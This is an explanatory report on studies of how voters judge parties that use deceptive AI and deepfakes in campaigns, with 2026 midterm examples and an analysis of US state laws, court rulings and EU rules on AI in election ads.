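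The chatbot campaign was open about using AI and deceived nobody, yet its reputation suffered more than the parties' reputations did in Study 3. This is most likely because the organization was unnamed and people had no settled opinion of it. The comparison groups also differed, since the one in the chatbot study read about a human campaigner and the one in Study 3 read nothing. The chatbot campaign always took a position that the participant disagreed with, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch caution that the penalty may be smaller when people agree with the campaign.

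An experiment in India was closer in design to Study 3 and had a similar result. During the country's 2024 election, Neyazi, Tan and Kuru showed 1,627 people news stories that varied in how they covered the growing use of deepfakes. They report in *Campaign Deepfakes and Affective Polarization* (2025) that reading about the other side's deepfakes did not polarize people's views of coalitions, parties or leaders. This suggests that steady ratings are not unique to America's two-party system, and it extends the finding from parties to their leaders. However, polarization is the gap between people's views of the two sides, which is not quite the same as a fall in the offender's rating.

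### Ratings of parties, ratings of candidates and votes

Party ratings can stay the same while opinions of a politician change. In *Do Microtargeted Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes*, Dobber, Metoui and colleagues showed a political deepfake to some of their 278 participants. Attitudes towards the politician in the video fell significantly, but attitudes towards his party remained similar to those in the control group. He was the target of the deepfake, not its creator, but voters could likewise think less of a candidate who uses deceptive AI without thinking less of the party.

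Later researchers have not always kept this distinction. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites Jungherr and colleagues for the claim that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and media than to change any single candidate's favorability. But the experiments by Jungherr and colleagues measured neither candidate favorability nor trust in the media.

Votes can differ from both kinds of rating, because a vote is a choice between alternatives. A Democrat who thinks less of a Democratic candidate after a fake video may still prefer that candidate to any Republican. In a primary, the same voter could vote against the candidate without helping the other party. Some voters might also stay home, so the candidate could lose votes even if party ratings never moved. According to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*,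 the New York University team asked people how likely they were to vote for its fictional candidates, but their answers are weak evidence about a real election.

A party may also gain from deceiving voters with AI. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports an experiment with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands, in which deepfakes damaged the reputation of the politician shown even when viewers realized the videos were fake. In South Africa, Wack and Parry's *Synthetic Diversity* tested ads based on a secessionist movement's use of AI-generated presenters. Presenters who appeared to share the viewer's ethnicity were better at winning support, even when the ads carried AI labels. A campaign's gains might therefore outweigh a small penalty, even after people discover the deception.

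## What does the finding mean for rules on AI in elections?

Jungherr and colleagues use their results to make an argument about incentives:

1. A party may gain an advantage by deceiving voters with AI.
2. Voters who learn of the deception disapprove, but they do not rate the party lower.
3. Other people bear the cost. Voters lose trust and feel less in control, and everyone who develops or uses AI faces more public pressure for sweeping restrictions.
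4. Public disapproval alone therefore gives parties little reason to stop.

The party ratings support the second step. The evidence that others bear the consequences is more mixed, because support for a moratorium and confidence in elections did not change in every group. None of the three studies measured whether deception gives a party an advantage.

### How the policy conclusion changed

In the May 2025 version, Jungherr and colleagues called for "targeted regulatory oversight" and argued against banning AI in elections altogether.

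That recommendation went beyond the researchers' data. They did not ask whether people wanted AI out of elections entirely, and they did not test whether targeted rules work better than blanket ones.

The abstract of the journal version drops the recommendation and concludes only that disapproval does not directly give parties an incentive to avoid deception, "at least in the polarized political environment of the US." The researchers also added a comparison with gun control, where legislators have not acted despite strong and lasting public concern. They now treat the rise in support for restrictions as symbolic pressure on policymakers, not as a sign that new laws are coming.

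If public support for halting AI seldom becomes law, AI developers lose less from deceptive campaigning than the 2025 version of the paper implied.

Gun control is a poor guide to rules on AI in elections, however, because state legislatures have passed such rules quickly. The number of states with laws on political deepfakes rose from 21 to 28 in 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Annual Report* (2025). Massachusetts is more like the gun control case. In *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind*, Curi and Deehan (2026) reported in August that the state Senate had not acted on the House's bills, which left voters without protection for the midterms.

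### Do political deepfakes work?

If a fake video wins no votes, even a tiny penalty should discourage a party from making one. The incentive argument therefore depends on how much deepfakes harm their targets.

In the first of the two 2020 experiments that WashU describes, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed people a simulated Facebook feed with real news about the Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about candidate Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text or a skit by an impersonator. Others contained an ordinary attack ad or nothing extra. The video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%. The video worsened opinions of Warren, but not significantly more than the audio, the text or the attack ad did.

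In the second experiment, people tried to tell deepfakes from real clips. They found sensational fakes easiest to spot. While 89% identified a fake video of Donald Trump resigning, only 21% identified one of Hillary Clinton making a mild point about a tax plan. The most damaging fabrications may therefore be the least believable. Deepfakes have become more realistic since 2020, but a plain text deceived as many people as the video did, so realism may matter less than expected.

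An American and Dutch experiment, reported by PsyPost, found that a fake can also do harm without deceiving anyone. In 2021, Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and three colleagues showed participants either a genuine political address or a manipulated one. In the American fake, the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathize with the Capitol rioters, and in the Dutch one, the moderate Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma seemed to give an extreme speech against immigration.

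The damage was largest among people who had supported the politician. A fact-check made viewers more doubtful of the video but did not repair the politician's reputation. Most of the damage faded within the week.

Courts and regulators have the least time to respond just before voting, so a party would gain most from a fake released then. But because the comparison group saw a genuine address, the experiment cannot show that a deepfake does more harm than a conventional attack. Together, the two research teams' results suggest that deepfakes can hurt an opponent, but that an ordinary attack ad could often do as much.

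Lower production costs may lead campaigns to use AI. In McLaughlin (2026), *Why deepfake political ads are fooling older Americans*, the co-founder of an advertising technology firm estimates that a television spot that once cost $10,000 to $15,000 to make can now cost as little as $50. Persuasion may not be the only benefit. In *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026), FiftyPlusOne speculates that campaigns make such videos to excite online supporters, which can bring in donations and followers.

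Using AI may also hurt parties in ways that voters' ratings do not measure. The Decoder's *US campaigns now run on AI at nearly every step*, drawing on New York Times reporting, says that progressive groups have received angry emails about their use of AI and that unionized campaign staff worry about their jobs. Republican strategists face less resistance from their own side. This may help explain why Republicans appeared to use the technology more often than Democrats in a review of public ads for Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026).

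### Targeted rules or broad restrictions?

Jungherr and colleagues worry that sweeping bans would hinder experimentation and delay non-deceptive uses of AI without reducing the risk much. For example, they argued in the 2025 version that cheaper campaign operations could help more people run for office, and a ban on all campaign AI would remove that help along with the fakes. Stopping only the development of more powerful AI would do little about deceptive campaigning, because campaigns can already make convincing fakes with existing tools.

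Precaution can also be defended on democratic grounds, because people who have to live with a technology have a claim to decide how much risk to accept. They may willingly give up some innovation for safety. The researchers call the preference for safety-first regulation "rational" given the threats people perceive, and in 2025 they urged that debates on AI governance take more account of public opinion. Some people want precaution even without reading about campaign videos. More than a quarter of Study 2's control group, which read about none, supported a moratorium, and later polls found majorities for a conditional pause. The studies did not measure the downsides of restrictions, so they do not test the worry about lost innovation.

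What the finding means for rules depends largely on whether people's support for restrictions is a settled judgment or a reaction to a vivid example. In Study 2, reading one paragraph changed some answers, which is a reason not to treat a single poll as a mandate. But public opinion often responds to events, and a demand for safety rules is no less legitimate because an accident prompted it.

Support for election rules rose more than support for a moratorium, which favors the targeted approach. But the public might draw the line differently from the researchers. For fourteen of the fifteen tasks in Study 1, including AI-written emails and tailored ads, most people who rated the task thought campaigns should not act this way. A law aimed only at deception would not restrict many of those uses.

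### Two attack ads from the 2026 midterms

In March 2026, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, released a deepfake video of James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas. In the video, according to Reuters, he beams in front of a Texas flag and appears to call radicalized white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat. The words came from social media posts he had written years earlier, but he never filmed the scene. The label "AI-generated" appeared in small type in the lower right corner.

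The committee's communications director, Joanna Rodriguez, defended the video by pointing out that it used "James Talarico's own words." Talarico's spokesperson, JT Ennis, replied that his opponents were making deepfakes to mislead Texans. The two sides disagree about what counts as deception. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist quoted by The Decoder, considers AI videos of opponents acceptable if they reflect real statements, while the National Democratic Training Committee rejects them outright.

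A later ad by Ken Paxton, Talarico's Republican opponent, went further by altering some of Talarico's wording and taking some of his remarks out of context, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, thought Paxton would have done better to use only the real quotes than to risk a backlash against AI.

The ad against Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, showed events that never happened. A group called MAGA KY ran it before his May primary. It showed him holding hands with two left-wing Democrats, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ilhan Omar, and checking into a hotel with them. The narrator called this a betrayal of Trump and Kentucky conservatives. Massie told McLaughlin that the ad's makers hoped older voters would not realize it was "an AI-generated lie."

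The sponsor disclosed the use of AI. McLaughlin mentions a small disclaimer, and the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* reports that the ad opened with a notice saying it was "satirical" and made with AI. The hotel scene may have been a metaphor for Massie's voting record, but parts of the footage looked realistic enough that an inattentive viewer could take the scene literally.

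Massie lost the primary, but that does not show that the ad worked or that voters forgave it, because nobody knows how he would have done without it. His opponent, Ed Gallrein, had Trump's endorsement, and the Washington Examiner calls the race the most expensive primary in history. MAGA KY is a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with a candidate. It was not on the ballot, so voters who resented the ad could punish only Gallrein.

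Other races are no easier to interpret. In the Texas Republican Senate primary, Paxton ran an AI video of his rival John Cornyn dancing with a Democratic congresswoman, and Cornyn answered with an AI video of Paxton driving with women labeled as his mistresses. Cornyn lost, but because both campaigns used AI, a candidate who used it was likely to lose whatever voters thought of it. Even when only one side uses a deepfake, the ad may win some votes and lose others, and the result shows only the total.

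### What state laws require

Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame a patchwork of state laws for the many AI ads that carry no disclosure. In the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026), Stefani Langehennig, an AI policy scholar at the University of Denver, says about seven in ten AI ads carry no disclosure. That figure includes harmless uses of AI and does not measure how many ads broke a law.

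Langehennig cites a June 2026 count by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) that found 31 states with election deepfake laws. Of these, 28 require disclosure, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibit certain deepfakes even if they carry a warning. Axios' *Michigan confronts AI election deepfakes* (2026) cites an NCSL count of about 29 states with laws in effect in August. That count may be lower because courts had struck down some laws.

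The details of rules on AI in elections vary widely, as examples from Langehennig, Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026) and MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* show.

| State | What the law does | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Louisiana | Requires a warning on certain ads that falsely depict state or local candidates | $2,000 fine and two years in prison |
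| Oregon | Requires candidates to disclose AI in campaign ads | $10,000 fine |
| Maryland | Bans certain deceptive election deepfakes all year, with or without a warning | $5,000 fine and five years in prison |
| Minnesota | Makes it a crime to knowingly share a deepfake within 90 days of an election in order to harm a candidate or influence the result | Criminal penalties |

These laws have large gaps. Louisiana's exempts ads about candidates for federal office, so it would not have covered the ads about Talarico or Massie. Both ads also carried some form of disclosure, which can satisfy a labeling law if it is clear. FiftyPlusOne notes that many state rules apply only in the last 60 or 90 days before an election. That window fits the evidence that the damage fades, but it would miss a video released in March for a November vote. Many laws also bind only campaigns, not ordinary social media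 users. Jungherr and colleagues point out that AI now lets supporters make near-professional content themselves, so a party could benefit from a fake it did not produce.

Satire creates another difficulty. Oregon's first investigation concerns Jonathan Lockwood, who ran unsuccessfully for Congress. One of his ads showed his opponent and the governor with glowing red eyes, chasing frightened children. He told officials that his ads were too outlandish for anyone to mistake for reality.

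### How courts have ruled

The First Amendment strongly protects political speech, even when it is false. Courts often apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content, which means the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

California's broadest law banned deceptive AI content in political ads within 120 days of an election unless the ads carried a "manipulated" label. A federal judge temporarily blocked it in October 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). The state had argued in *Kohls v. Bonta* that the law targeted knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm and protected parody and satire. In 2025, a court blocked much of the law on First Amendment grounds, according to MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026).

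A second California law required social media companies to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report. The Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes* reports that the judge found that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The October 2024 ruling left in place a narrower requirement that candidates and political committees disclose AI in their own ads.

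Hawaii lost a similar case in January 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the judge faulted the state for not showing that its law would work better than teaching voters digital and political literacy. She also worried that officials could enforce the law selectively against views they disliked. The evidence for literacy training as an alternative is mixed. Barari, Lucas and Munger found that people with high digital literacy improved most at spotting fakes, but in the experiment by Hameleers and colleagues, media literacy warnings had almost no effect.

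Montana bans AI content meant to deceive voters within 60 days of an election. KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026) reports that the mailers in dispute there showed three candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun buttons. In September 2026, a federal judge barred the state from enforcing the law against Dan Bartel, the former legislator responsible for the mailers, and his political committee. The order allowed them to run the ads they had planned for the general election, according to Lutey's *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* (2026).

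Minnesota's ban has survived so far, but for procedural reasons. In February 2026, a federal appeals court refused to block it because the politician who challenged it had waited 16 months to ask, as Law360's *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (2026) reports. A separate suit by the social media company X was still pending in September. In December 2025, X lost its argument based on Section 230, but the ruling let its free speech claim proceed, according to FindLaw.

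### Federal and European rules

No federal law specifically regulates AI in political ads. Before the November election, House Democrats planned to push for one in 2027 if they won control of the chamber. Congress has left room for state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

The European Union has focused on transparency. Since October 2025, according to The Decoder, political ads must carry a clear label and disclose who paid for them, how much was spent and which election they concern. Advertisers need people's explicit and separate consent to target them with political ads, and they may not build profiles from sensitive data such as ethnic background or political views. These rules apply whether or not an ad uses AI. The EU's AI Act also requires labels on deepfakes in key cases, a rule that was due to take effect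 on August 2, 2026.

Before Germany's 2025 election, six parties also signed a voluntary agreement to label AI-generated images, video and audio, and not to use deepfakes to show opponents saying things they never said. The far-right AfD and the left-wing populist BSW did not sign.

### Which rules would make deception more expensive?

Fines alone would probably deter few well-funded groups. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 164 AI ads by early September. Those ads accounted for nearly $80 million in spending, or just under $500,000 each on average. Oregon's maximum fine of $10,000 is about 2% of that average. Prison is a more serious threat, but prosecutors may have to prove what the person who shared the fake knew and intended.

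A court order to remove an ad would directly reduce the benefit of deception, but only if it came within days. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) that in most states, candidates shown in a deepfake can sue the sponsor to have it taken down. Platforms could act faster, and Section 230 does not stop them from adopting their own rules, such as a ban on repeat offenders, one of the election proposals in Study 2.

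Labels hurt a campaign only if viewers notice them and hold the use of AI against it. The experiment with fictional candidates found that labels did hurt the campaign, but Kuckuk (2025), an NCSL analyst, told Vermont lawmakers that the effects of labels are small and depend on their wording. Labels may also make deception less effective. Langehennig cites two experiments with 7,579 Americans in which warnings on misleading AI images made people less likely to believe the posts, although labels that only identified content as AI-generated barely changed people's willingness to share the posts. The fake Pelosi and Buma videos showed that a fake may harm its target even when viewers don't believe it.

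The EU's requirement to name an ad's sponsor makes it easier to hold the right party responsible. But people in Study 3 knew which party was responsible and still did not rate it lower, so naming the sponsor may not be enough, at least in the United States. The consent rule could do more by limiting how precisely a party can aim a fake at the voters most likely to respond to it.

A party that breaks a voluntary pledge faces no legal penalty, but opponents can accuse it of breaking its word as well as deceiving voters. In Georgia, Senator Jon Ossoff's campaign pledged not to use deepfakes that fabricate opponents' words or actions to mislead voters, after a Republican rival released a deepfake of him. Study 3 did not test whether voters react more strongly when a party breaks such a pledge.
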